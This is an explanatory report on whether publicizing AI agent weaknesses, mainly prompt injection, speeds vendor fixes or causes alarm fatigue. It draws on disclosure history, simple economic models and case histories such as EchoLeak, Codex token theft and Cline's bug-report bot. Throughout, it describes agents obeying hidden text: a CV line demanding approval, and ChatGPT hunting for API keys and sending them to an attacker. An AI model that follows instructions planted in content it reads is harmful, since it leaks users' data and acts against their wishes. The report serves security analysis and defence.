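# Does publicizing known AI agent weaknesses speed fixes or cause alarm fatigue?

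## What a known AI agent weakness is, and what publicity could change

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a user, for example by reading mail, browsing the web or running code. Security researchers have repeatedly shown that outsiders can take control of agents, often by prompt injection. In this attack, someone places text in material the agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Many of these demonstrations exploit weaknesses that vendors already knew about, and people in the field disagree about whether publicizing such weaknesses helps. Some expect publicity to push vendors to fix them and users to be more careful, while others expect people to start ignoring warnings if they keep hearing about a flaw nobody can fully remove.

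In 2025, for example, the security firm Zenity demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT through a shared document. *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*, a report in The Decoder, describes how a user asked for a summary of a meeting and ChatGPT instead searched the user's linked files for API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another, and sent them to an outside server. News like this draws two reactions: hope that the problem will finally be fixed, and weariness at hearing about it again. When OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection would probably never go away entirely, VentureBeat told its business readers that security practitioners had known this for years and that only the admission was new.

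### Why an agent obeys text it was only supposed to read

The weakness matters because agents have tools. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, lists a remote browser, a terminal for running code and connections to outside services such as Google Drive, all in one product. An agent with these tools that follows instructions in a stranger's text can send files or change records, not just give a bad answer as a chatbot without tools would.

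Suppose a recruiter asks an AI system to score job applications, and one candidate has hidden a sentence in a CV telling the system to approve it. The software around the model joins the developer's instructions, the recruiter's request and the text of the CV into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model then writes its answer by repeatedly predicting a likely next token and adding it to the sequence. It can't reliably distinguish the CV text it should assess from the instructions it should follow, so if the hidden sentence makes approval the most likely continuation, the system approves the application. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker doesn't interact with the AI system directly and only writes text that it later processes.

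The recruiting example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025. Its author, David C, is the centre's technical director for platforms research. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which a web visitor types database commands into an ordinary form field. Programmers can stop SQL injection completely by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Developers can train a model to give priority to their own instructions, label outside text as data, or run a detector over it, but these measures add a distinction that the technology does not inherently make. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy",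 a privileged program that a less privileged party can always hope to trick into using its privileges.

It is debatable whether prompt injection will always be possible. David C writes that it may well never be totally mitigated, while Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, calls prevention impossible in the general case. A reader commented under Schneier's post that the paper he linked is about users trying to get around a model's rules, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. This is a fair objection to "impossible", but it does not help anyone running an agent today, because the models now on sale take in everything as one stream.

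### The state of defences in 2026

Vendors and governments broadly agree with this diagnosis. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about its Atlas browser, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). The company responded by using reinforcement learning to train an automated attacker that searches for working attacks, so that engineers can patch them before criminals find them. In May 2026 the US agency CISA (2026) and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain issued joint guidance whose title recommends "careful adoption" of agents.

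The defences have improved a good deal within those limits. Anthropic tested its Opus 5 model for prompt injection before releasing it in July 2026, and Schneier quotes the results on the security firm Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks. The figures give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
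| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

The Decoder noted that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in a separate test of browser agents with 129 scenarios. Anthropic's next large model did even better on the Gray Swan benchmark, according to the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September.

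TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) described low failure rates for attacks typed directly into the chat and higher ones for indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content. The pattern continued in October, when OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026) reported that Sol withstood 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, which means it failed against one in 10,000 direct attacks and roughly one in 35 indirect ones. Indirect attacks are the ones that matter for an agent reading strangers' web pages.

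A single attempt on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, so if real attacks resembled those in the benchmark, a malicious text that agents read a million times would still work about 2,000 times. Outside the benchmark, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute got coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to run an attacker's commands on the user's machine while the agents were checking untrusted code for security problems. The agents' existing safeguards did not stop the attack. Training agents on more attacks can also make them easier to hijack, as in research covered by Zorz (2026) in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*.

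Outsiders can follow this progress only where vendors publish results, and in June 2026 some vendors published more than others. VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four settings (tool use, coding, computer use and browsing) and OpenAI for one, while Google had published none for its Gemini 3 models. The improvement since 2025 coincided with heavy press coverage of prompt injection, but we can't tell from these scores how much was due to that coverage and how much to the companies' own testing or their customers' demands.

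### Two meanings of "known"

In this report, a known weakness is a flaw, or a class of flaw, that the vendor or the public had heard of before the publicity in question.

A known weakness can be a specific bug that one company is responsible for fixing. For example, Zenity showed that an attacker could make Salesforce's Einstein assistant replace customers' email addresses with ones the attacker controlled. Salesforce said it had fixed the flaw on July 11, 2025, about four weeks before Zenity's co-founder Michael Bargury publicized it.

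Prompt injection as a class has neither. The name dates from 2022, and The Decoder traces the problem back at least to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Zenity's demonstrations in the summer of 2025 affected products from OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Cursor and Salesforce, and fixing the flaw in Salesforce's Einstein did not protect the others. New agents launch with the same weakness, so the next demonstration reveals a new bug of a kind already known.

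Press reports can blur the difference between a fixable bug and an incurable weakness. In July 2026, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents in ten days and that the flaw was the same each time. One of the teams, Manifold Security, had found that another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's mail, documents and calendar. The cause was a missing check in Claude for Chrome's code, an error of a kind that programmers routinely patch. A reader who takes it for another instance of an incurable problem will expect too little of the vendor.

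The older database attack suggests how long a whole class of weakness can last. By David C's account, researchers described it in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and it became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. A complete technical fix existed, but publicity alone did not get people to adopt it quickly. David C fears a similar wave of breaches from prompt injection, which has no such fix.

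### Fixes, mitigations and warnings

A fix removes the flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes an attack less likely or less damaging. Vendors' announcements do not always make clear which they have shipped, but a distinction drawn by Zenity helps to tell them apart. Zenity calls training adjustments, statistical filters and written instructions to the model "soft boundaries", because they make bad behaviour less likely. "Hard boundaries" make an action technically impossible. For example, Microsoft's Copilot blocks image addresses that could carry data out. A hard boundary can completely fix a particular bug but only mitigate the wider class, because the model is still just as easy to mislead into doing harm in other ways. Hard boundaries also reduce functionality, and Zenity says that vendors often loosen them under competitive pressure.

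The NCSC gives similar advice. David C wants designers to rely on safeguards outside the model, and he passes on the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to tools the stranger should not control. He also recommends logging tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries, and warns buyers about any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

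A warning in the documentation doesn't change the software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has told users not to trust the company's agents with sensitive data. Such advice may protect the people who follow it, but it also shifts the work of preventing harm from the vendor to users. The Decoder objected for this reason when OpenAI compared the problem to scams, arguing that people can learn to recognize a scam, whereas only the vendor can change how its model treats hidden text. Counting a warning as a vendor's "response" to publicity would make publicity look more effective than it is.

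### How a flaw becomes public

Most reports begin in private, when the finder tells only the vendor. If the report goes no further, the public never learns of the flaw, whether or not the vendor fixes it.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately and promises to publish after a fix or an agreed deadline, commonly 90 days. In full disclosure, the finder publishes the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists, so users, the vendor and attackers all learn of the flaw at the same time. Security researchers have argued for decades over which practice protects people better.

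Disclosure is when information about a flaw first becomes public. Publicity is the attention that follows, such as press coverage, a catchy name or a conference talk. It can come long after disclosure or not at all.

A CVE record is a public numbered entry for one vulnerability, which security teams use to track what they must fix. Prompt injection flaws can receive one. Cross cites CVE-2025-32711, assigned to EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without any action by the user. But each record covers a specific flaw in a specific product, so prompt injection in general has no number. Flaws in services that run on the vendor's own computers often have no record either, because customers have nothing to install, so a count of CVE records will miss many agent weaknesses.

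### What publicity could change

"Does publicity work?" is too vague to test. Three narrower outcomes can be measured.

Publicity could most obviously change how soon the vendor acts, counted in days from the private report, from disclosure or from the first wave of press coverage. The starting point matters because Salesforce fixed the weakness before the publicity, so counting from the conference talk would make the talk look irrelevant. But a vendor that knows a talk is coming has a reason to finish early, and the prospect of publicity may speed up the fix more than the publicity itself.

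The next step is deployment, when the people who run the software install the released fix. Customers have almost nothing to install when the vendor hosts the agent, since one change on the vendor's servers reaches all of them. Deployment matters for coding agents, browser extensions and other software that people install on their own machines, where a fix can go uninstalled for months.

Publicity could also change what users do. Manifold rated the Claude for Chrome flaw as high severity by default and critical for people who had turned on "Act without asking" mode. Anyone who read the news and turned that mode off was safer the same day, without a patch. Organizations can make larger changes. David C advises them not to use a language model where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, and the AI Now Institute wants agents kept out of critical infrastructure. Since no vendor can fix the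 whole class of prompt injection flaws, such changes may be the main benefit of publicizing them, but they depend on people still paying attention.

### Three things people call alarm fatigue

Alarm fatigue occurs when people respond less to warnings because they have already received many. The term covers at least three processes with different causes and cures.

Habituation is the automatic decline in attention to a repeated stimulus, such as a warning, and it happens whether or not the warning is true. Agents that ask permission before each action can cause it. A developer who has approved two hundred harmless commands is likely to approve the next without reading it. The AI Now Institute cites this "prompt fatigue" as a reason not to count on human oversight. Changing how a warning looks, or showing it less often, might help.

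The cry-wolf effect is a loss of trust in a source of warnings because earlier warnings proved false. Prompt injection is an awkward case. The demonstrations are real, so the warnings are technically true, but a person who has read ten alarming headlines, kept using an agent for a year and lost nothing may well regard them as false alarms.

Report overload occurs when the people who fix weaknesses receive more reports than they can check and act on. An engineer can fall behind without being bored by the reports or distrusting them. Duplicates make the overload worse. Zorz's article is about test teams whose thousands of successful prompt injections may be a single attack found repeatedly, and a vendor that receives all of those reports has to sort them before it can fix anything. An overloaded engineer needs fewer duplicates or more colleagues, so redesigning the warnings would not help.

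## The arguments and models for and against publicity

Most of the arguments about publicizing prompt injection come from the older dispute between full and coordinated disclosure.

### From Bugtraq to the 90-day deadline

Bugtraq, a mailing list for discussing security flaws, began in 1993 and became the home of full disclosure in the 1990s. Full disclosure often meant publishing an exploit, the code or steps that turn a flaw into an attack. Many in that community distrusted the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US government-funded clearing house for flaw reports. They believed it told only vendors about the flaws it knew of, as the security expert Russ Cooper explained in Government Technology's *CERT Crafts New Policy for Publishing Software Flaws*. Bugtraq later closed, and the researcher Jonathan Brossard relaunched it in August 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Bugtraq Mailing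 List Relaunches to Support Cybersecurity Community* (2026).

As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) decided in October 2000 to publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not the vendor had a patch, but not to distribute exploits. It thought a shorter deadline was unrealistic for large organizations. It also rejected silence, because researchers who saw nothing happening would publish on their own to pressure the vendor to act. The policy allowed more time for "hard" changes, such as changes to a standard or to the core of an operating system. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline and this exception. Removing prompt injection would be a "hard" change, because it would mean changing how language models take in text.

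Project Zero, a Google team that looks for serious flaws in widely used software, became known for a 90-day deadline. From 2021 it also allowed up to 30 more days for users to install the fix. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* permits exceptions, but the team has granted only five in 12 years. On November 13, Silvanovich's *Policy and Disclosure* (2026) dropped the extra 30 days and announced that the deadline would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic announced in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) that from January 2027 it would give other software makers 30 days for serious flaws it finds in their products and 45 days for the rest, with more time for flaws that nobody can fix quickly.

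### Does secrecy still protect anyone?

Both organizations shortened their deadlines because of rediscovery, which happens when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until attackers find it, and AI tools have made finding flaws much easier.

Maintainers of open-source software had been debating this since April on oss-security, a public mailing list. Stanley (2026) started the thread, *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*. He helps handle flaw reports for the cloud software OpenStack, and he was tempted to give up on embargoes (agreed periods of secrecy) for any flaw found with a large language model. Clemens Lang of Red Hat replied that independent groups were reporting the same flaws to his team during the embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a maintainer of the Linux kernel, was seeing duplicate reports within the few days it took to merge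 a fix. Jacob Bachmeyer took the most radical position, arguing that maintainers should assume such flaws are already public and refuse the embargo, because it causes delay and the next person to find the flaw may be a criminal.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wanted a similar rule for the kernel. Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, had seen up to three reports of one bug within two days and largely agreed. But he thought the claim "only 99.9% true", because a skilled or lucky user can get a tool to find something that others would miss. The kernel developers adopted the rule. Under the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, anyone who finds a bug with AI must treat it as public, but should not post the reproducer (the program or steps that trigger the bug).

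Secrecy also makes report overload worse. People who write to a private list can't see what others have sent, so maintainers spend their time sorting duplicates, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. Stanley added in a later message to the oss-sec mailing list that overworked coordinators were accidentally breaking embargoes and that a public report would let more of the community help.

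This is good evidence that well-meaning researchers find the same flaws, but weaker evidence about attackers, who don't send in reports. Nobody in the thread gave a rate of rediscovery. The problem is not entirely new. In *Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, Jericho (2026) names six finders of a single Windows flaw in 2009. He also describes how the embargo on Dirty Frag, a Linux flaw, failed in May 2026. A researcher noticed the fix in the kernel's public code, worked out what it was for and published an exploit five days early, without having to discover the flaw independently.

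Some people still see a case for secrecy. A participant called ROI AI, whom Bachmeyer came to suspect of being a bot, objected that public reports put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers. The same participant had privately reported a serious OpenStack flaw that was then made public, and said they would not have reported it had they known that would happen. If many researchers felt that way, vendors would hear of fewer flaws. Fox (2026), writing for Red Hat in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that the speed of AI does not remove the need for a process based on people and trust. Schneier (2026), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, shared a June article by Melissa Hathaway, who wants governments and vendors to coordinate disclosure more closely and repair software faster. Silvanovich also sees some short-term benefit in delay, which is why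 Project Zero is shortening its deadline in steps.

For AI agents, the dispute matters when the flaw is a specific bug that attackers may not have found, such as the missing check in Claude for Chrome. It matters little for prompt injection as a class, which has been public for years. Rediscovery is a reason to disclose a flaw early, but it isn't evidence that repeated coverage of the same flaw helps.

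### The best case for each side

The case for publicity begins with vendors' weak financial incentive to fix flaws, since they pay for the fix while their customers suffer most of the harm if there isn't one. Schneier writes in *The Non-Security of Secrecy* that before researchers routinely published bugs, software companies denied that the bugs existed and didn't bother to fix them. Elias Levy, whose company SecurityFocus published exploits, told Government Technology in 2000 that many vendors called a flaw "merely a theoretical problem" until somebody wrote an exploit. A video of an agent mailing out a user's files is similarly hard to dismiss as theoretical.

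Publicity also informs customers. Schneier compares this to telephone companies, which have to improve their service when the public can see and compare their outages. Published attacks could similarly help a business choose between two agents, even if neither vendor could remove the flaw. Secrecy works only if attackers can't find flaws on their own and vendors will spend money fixing flaws the public doesn't know about. Schneier rejected both assumptions in *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* (2007).

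Opponents of that view have long pointed out that attackers read the same publications. In a 2001 essay, Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called publishing flaws "information anarchy" and accused researchers of arming hackers. Schneier (2001) set out to rebut that essay in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. CERT/CC withheld exploits for much the same reason as Culp gave, since in its experience they harmed far more people than they helped.

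A better argument against repeated publicity is that more attention can do harm even when the flaw is already known. Vendors told Silvanovich that an overly aggressive deadline would make them fix the bugs under that deadline before more severe ones. Press coverage could similarly lead an AI company's engineers to spend a week blocking one famous prompt instead of restricting what the agent can do. Vendors also warned that companies unable to meet a deadline might stop trying. And readers who hear repeatedly about a flaw they can do nothing about may miss an article that tells them to change a setting.

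### How a vendor decides when to release a fix

The economist Ashish Arora and co-authors modelled how a vendor decides when to release a fix. In their model, t is the number of days between the private report and the fix's release. The cost of producing the fix, C(t), falls as t grows, because hurried work is expensive. Customers' losses from attacks, L(t), rise as t grows. The vendor bears only a share s of those losses, through lost sales, compensation and damage to its reputation, so it chooses the t that minimizes C(t) + s × L(t).

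Suppose, with invented numbers, that releasing a fix after t days costs the vendor C = 3600/t and that customers lose L = 4t, or 4 units a day. If the vendor bears a quarter of the loss, it minimizes 3600/t + t. Waiting one more day saves it about 3600/t² in patch costs and adds 1 unit to its share of the loss. These are equal at 60 days, so the vendor releases the fix then. If disclosure brings in more attackers and quadruples the daily loss to 16 units, the vendor minimizes 3600/t + 4t and releases the fix after 30 days.

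If attackers already know about a flaw, another article about it doesn't raise the daily loss. It can speed the fix only by raising s, by making more customers blame the vendor. Raising s from 0.25 to 0.36 moves the release from day 30 to day 25.

| Illustrative case | Patch cost | Customers' daily loss | Vendor's share | Fix released on day | Customers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw | 3,600/t | 4 | 0.25 | 60 | 240 |
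| Public flaw | 3,600/t | 16 | 0.25 | 30 | 480 |
| Public flaw, further article | 3,600/t | 16 | 0.36 | 25 | 400 |
| Public flaw, fix 100 times as costly | 360,000/t | 16 | 0.25 | 300 | 4,800 |
| The same costly flaw, further article | 360,000/t | 16 | 0.36 | 250 | 4,000 |

In this example, disclosure halves the time to a fix but doubles customers' losses, because they spend 30 days under heavy attack instead of 60 under light attack. A faster fix therefore doesn't prove that disclosure helped customers.

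A deadline does better than immediate disclosure here. If the finder promises to publish on day 45, the vendor releases the fix that day, just before the losses jump, and customers lose 180. With a 30-day deadline they lose 120. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *"Faux" Disclosure*, a contributor argued against Schneier, after the 2006 Black Hat security conference, that the threat of disclosure forces vendors to act. The threat stops working if the deadline is too short. With 15 days, the vendor would rather miss the deadline and release on day 30, and customers lose 300.

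The calculation changes if attackers have independently found the flaw before the embargo starts and the vendor doesn't know they have it. Customers then lose 16 a day during the embargo, or 720 under the 45-day deadline, compared with 480 under immediate disclosure. They also lose 480 under a 30-day deadline, because the vendor releases the fix on the same day as it would under immediate disclosure. Overall, these numbers favour a short deadline over both a long embargo and immediate disclosure, and Project Zero and Anthropic have adopted roughly this policy. However, the model leaves out the main reason to tell users sooner, which is that some can protect themselves once they know.

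The last two rows of the table are closest to prompt injection. If a fix costs a hundred times as much as the ordinary bug's, the vendor takes 300 days, or 250 after a further article, and would miss any of the deadlines now in use. The article also raises the vendor's minimum cost from 2,400 to 2,880. If a warning in the documentation persuades customers that they are responsible for any harm, s falls back to 0.25, the vendor saves 480 and the fix slips back to day 300. The same warning would save only 48 for the ordinary bug. If writing and defending a warning costs 100, the vendor therefore publishes one only for the costly bug and responds to an article about the ordinary bug by fixing it sooner.

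The model can represent report overload as a higher patch cost. If overload doubles the cost of fixing an ordinary public flaw quickly, the best release day moves from day 30 to about day 42. Publicity that attracts many duplicate reports could therefore delay the fix.

The model can't be used to estimate how large any of these effects are. Arora and co-authors also used real patch records to measure how vendors responded to disclosure, and those records are a better guide to the size of the effects.

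### How a user decides whether to act

A similar calculation applies to the person who reads the warnings. Acting on them takes effort, such as changing a setting or giving up a convenient agent. A person who weighs this up acts when the estimated chance of harm, multiplied by the loss, is greater than the effort.

People have to estimate the chance from experience. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to do this. After n alarms, k of which came true, it estimates the chance that the next one will come true as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Someone who has heard no alarms starts at 1/2, and after n harmless alarms the estimate is 1/(n + 2). Suppose, again for illustration, that the loss would be 1,000 and the effort is 50. The first alarm is easily worth acting on because the expected loss is 500. After 18 harmless alarms, the estimate is 1/20 and the expected loss is 50, which no longer exceeds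 the effort, so the person ignores the 19th.

This is the cry-wolf effect, and here it comes from learning from the evidence rather than from stupidity or laziness. Ignoring the 19th alarm is sensible if the risk really is small. But the evidence can mislead. A user whose agent has leaked files may never find out, and will assume that no harm followed that alarm. There can also be no harm because people acted on the alarm in time.

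In the model, the effort of protecting oneself appears to matter as much as the number of warnings. If protection takes one click and costs 10 instead of 50, the same person keeps acting until the 99th alarm. If the 19th alarm turns out to be true, the estimate rises to 2/21 and the person acts on the next 19 alarms, even if all are harmless. These figures depend on the starting estimate of one half, which is far too high for most headlines. Someone who starts out more sceptical will stop sooner.

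Habituation reduces attention before the person has estimated anything, so it doesn't depend on this reasoning. A developer who approves commands unread may be convinced that prompt injection is dangerous, so higher stakes wouldn't necessarily help. Changing the warning's appearance might help, but it gives someone who doubts warnings because of past false alarms no new reason to believe them. Experiments can use this difference to distinguish habituation from the cry-wolf effect.

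### Bargury's case against treating injections as bugs

All these deadlines rest on the assumption that the vendor has something to fix. Zenity's co-founder, Bargury, challenged that assumption for AI agents in April 2025 in *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*. Vendors ask researchers to report successful injections privately, like ordinary flaws. Bargury argues that if the vendor blocks the reported prompt, another one will work, often on the same day. The user is no safer, and the word "fixed" gives defenders a false sense of security.

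Bargury sees a successful injection as demonstrating a design choice. An attacker who takes control of an agent can do whatever it can do for its user, so each vendor has traded some safety for power. In his view, customers can't judge that trade without vivid examples of what may go wrong, and vendors won't hold back powerful features unless the public is watching. He would treat injections like malware. When security companies find a new piece of malware, they publish its hash, a short fingerprint of the file, so that everyone can block it. They don't report each piece privately to Microsoft or Apple, and nobody considers malware "fixed" once a hash is published. He still sees a place for disclosure when a vendor has made a risky choice without realizing it, but thinks it should address the agent's architecture rather than one particular prompt.

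His company sells security for AI agents and benefits when people worry about them, but his argument still deserves an answer. The obvious answer is that any data leak is a vulnerability, whatever caused it. The kernel developers' definition supports this. They say a security bug gives an attacker a capability the attacker should not have on a correctly configured system, and that reporters should ask whether it crosses a trust boundary. When hidden text in a shared document makes ChatGPT send a user's API keys to a stranger, the stranger gets something he had no right to, and the user never agreed to it. The attack is therefore a vulnerability by this definition, and calling it a design choice makes it sound as though the user chose it.

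The disagreement shrinks when the attack is split into its parts. No vendor can yet stop hidden text from misleading the model, but the attack also needed a way to send the keys out of the system. A vendor can close that route with a hard boundary, such as Copilot's block on image addresses, so that no prompt can send data through it. A practical test of an announced fix is to reword the prompt. If the attack works again, the vendor has blocked only the original wording. If no wording works because the route is gone, the vendor has fixed a real bug, and reporting it privately was worthwhile.

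Bargury's exception for architecture covers most of this. His suggestion that reports of single prompts are nearly useless is less convincing. A vendor can train a model on many reported attacks as well as block them one by one, and unfamiliar attacks have low success rates against the newest models, which suggests that general resistance can improve. His comparison with malware is also imperfect. A hash identifies an exact copy of a file, but an attacker can reword a prompt in seconds, so defenders would have to share techniques rather than exact prompts. He is probably right that keeping those techniques secret gains little, since they apply to many products and attackers already know them.

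Bargury also attributes alarm fatigue to the false reassurance that follows each alarm, whereas the audience model attributes it to the number of alarms. If he is right, publishing fewer demonstrations would not help, but more honest announcements from vendors would.

### What each position predicts

Some of these positions are compatible, since publicity could both push vendors to act and tire users, but they lead to different predictions.

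| Position | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity puts pressure on vendors | Vendors fix publicized flaws sooner than equally severe flaws without coverage, even flaws they had known about for months | Coverage makes no difference to the timing |
| The threat of disclosure does the work | Fixes arrive shortly before deadlines and conference talks, and later coverage adds little | Vendors ignore deadlines and act only after the headlines |
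| The cost of the fix decides | Vendors repair specific bugs quickly, and answer publicity about prompt injection in general with mitigations and warnings | Vendors redesign their agents after coverage, at high cost |
| Injections are demonstrations (Bargury) | Reworded attacks soon succeed after a vendor blocks a prompt, while changes to the architecture last | Fixing single reported prompts also stops most new ones |
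| Repeated warnings cause a cry-wolf effect | People respond less after harmless alarms and more after real harm | People respond just as much after many harmless alarms |
| Repeated warnings cause habituation | Attention falls even when every warning is true, and recovers when the warning looks different | Attention falls only after false warnings |
| Publicity causes report overload | Fixes take longer as reports pile up, even for severe flaws | Vendors keep up as reports increase |

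The table's claims about vendors are harder to test than they look, because journalists don't choose flaws at random. They prefer severe flaws in famous products, which the vendor would probably have fixed quickly anyway. A researcher who simply compares how fast publicized and unpublicized flaws are fixed will therefore tend to overestimate the effect of publicity.

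## Case histories of publicized agent weaknesses

Press coverage can't have caused a fix that the vendor released before the coverage began. Dates can therefore rule out some explanations, even when there is no similar unpublicized flaw to compare. The table lists the dates for seven weaknesses that researchers reported privately and later made public.

| Weakness | Private report | Publication | Vendor's first reply | What changed | Time from report to change |
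|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | June 2025 | Accepted the report | Fix and CVE record | About 4 months |
| Bypass of ChatGPT's link filter | October 2024 | August 1, 2025 | No news of a fix by publication | Stronger mitigation | About 10 months |
| Token theft through OpenAI's Codex | December 16, 2025 | By April 1, 2026 | Gave it top priority | Fix, then further hardening | Under a week |
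| Cline's bug-report bot | January 1, 2026 | February 9, 2026 | None | Removal of the bot | 39 days, but 30 minutes after publication |
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | October 2025 | April 2026 | Confirmed it and paid $100 | Mitigation and documentation | Within about 6 months |
| File leak in Claude, later in Claude Cowork | October 25, 2025 | October 28, 2025, and January 2026 for Cowork | Closed the report as out of scope | Promise of an update | No fix when Cowork launched, 11 weeks later |
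| Command execution in the Model Context Protocol | January 7, 2026 | April 2026 | Called it expected behaviour | Documentation | No fix |

### Fixes that came before the headlines

The security firm Aim Security told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot, in January 2025. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Aim published its findings in June, after the fix, and they received heavy coverage.

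OpenAI moved faster on a flaw in Codex, its coding agent. An attacker could use a malicious branch (a parallel version of a project's code) to steal the token that gives Codex access to a user's account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Could Allow GitHub Token Theft* (2026), OpenAI released a first patch within a week of being told about the flaw and added more protections by late January. The flaw became public about two months later.

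Both were severe, specific bugs in the flagship products of companies with large security teams. Publicity could do little to speed up the fixes, although both vendors may have expected the finders to publish eventually.

A flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent for the command line, gives more support to the idea that an approaching publication date speeds up fixes. The security firm Tracebit reported the flaw on June 27, 2025, two days after the product's release. Google first gave it a low priority, then raised it to the highest on July 23 and released a patch on July 25. Tracebit published on July 28, as agreed. SecurityBrief Asia reported that Google raised the priority as the risk became clearer, and that alone may explain the faster work. The two sides may also have chosen July 28 because Google expected to have a patch ready by then.

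### Cline's half-hour fix

The best evidence that publicity can cause a fix comes from Cline, an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up a bot, based on Anthropic's Claude, to answer bug reports on GitHub. The bot read the title of each report, and anyone with a GitHub account could file a report. A malicious title could make the bot run commands, and an attacker could then steal the credentials Cline uses to publish new versions. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, many of which update automatically.

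In *Clinejection*, Adnan Khan says he reported the flaw on January 1 through GitHub's private channel and by email. He wrote to a Cline developer on January 8, to the chief executive on January 18 and to the company again on February 7, but received only what looked like an automatic reply with a ticket number. He published on February 9. In its own account, Cline agrees that it did nothing about the report until then, and says it removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes of his post. It later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable. Since no fix was under way before he published, his post must have prompted the removal.

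Cline's fix that day was incomplete. It also had to replace every credential that might have leaked, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages. On February 10 someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked all of them. On February 17 someone used the remaining token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. That version stayed up for about eight hours. Cline called the payload benign, but whoever held the token could have published malware instead. Haste may have contributed to the mistake, though Cline blames an npm page that showed no active tokens when one still existed.

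*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) considers whether full disclosure led to the break-in, with someone using Khan's post before Cline could react. The article traces the break-in to a GitHub issue with a malicious title. This attack could work only while the bot was running, so the attacker must have got in no later than half an hour after Khan published. Khan had also noticed suspicious failures in Cline's nightly builds between January 31 and February 3. The attacker probably had the token before the post appeared, in which case six weeks of keeping the flaw private had not prevented the theft. An earlier post might have led Cline to fix the flaw before anyone used it.

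### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, almost one a day. *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the page for the series, says he wanted to raise awareness and to expose unresponsive vendors so that they would act. The series comes closer than anything else to a test of repeated publicity, though he didn't design it as an experiment. The same few weaknesses appear in product after product. Rehberger also included flaws that vendors had already fixed, which would seldom make the news by themselves.

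Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, 27 of which are each about a single product. Of the other two, one covers research agents in general and one demonstrates a self-spreading "AI virus". The table below covers 17 of the 27 single-product posts, using Rehberger's notes on his contact with vendors, the titles of his posts and the vendors' own notices. It leaves out four posts on Windsurf, two on Google's Jules and one each on Codex, Cursor, Manus and Anthropic's file-access server, so the proportions may not hold for the whole series.

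| Product | Posts | State on publication day | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amp | 3 | Fixed | Fixes came before the posts |
| Amazon Q Developer | 3 | Fixed | Fixes on July 17 and July 29 |
| Amazon's Kiro | 1 | Fixed | Fix on August 1 |
| Claude Code | 1 | Fixed | Report on May 26, fix on June 6 |
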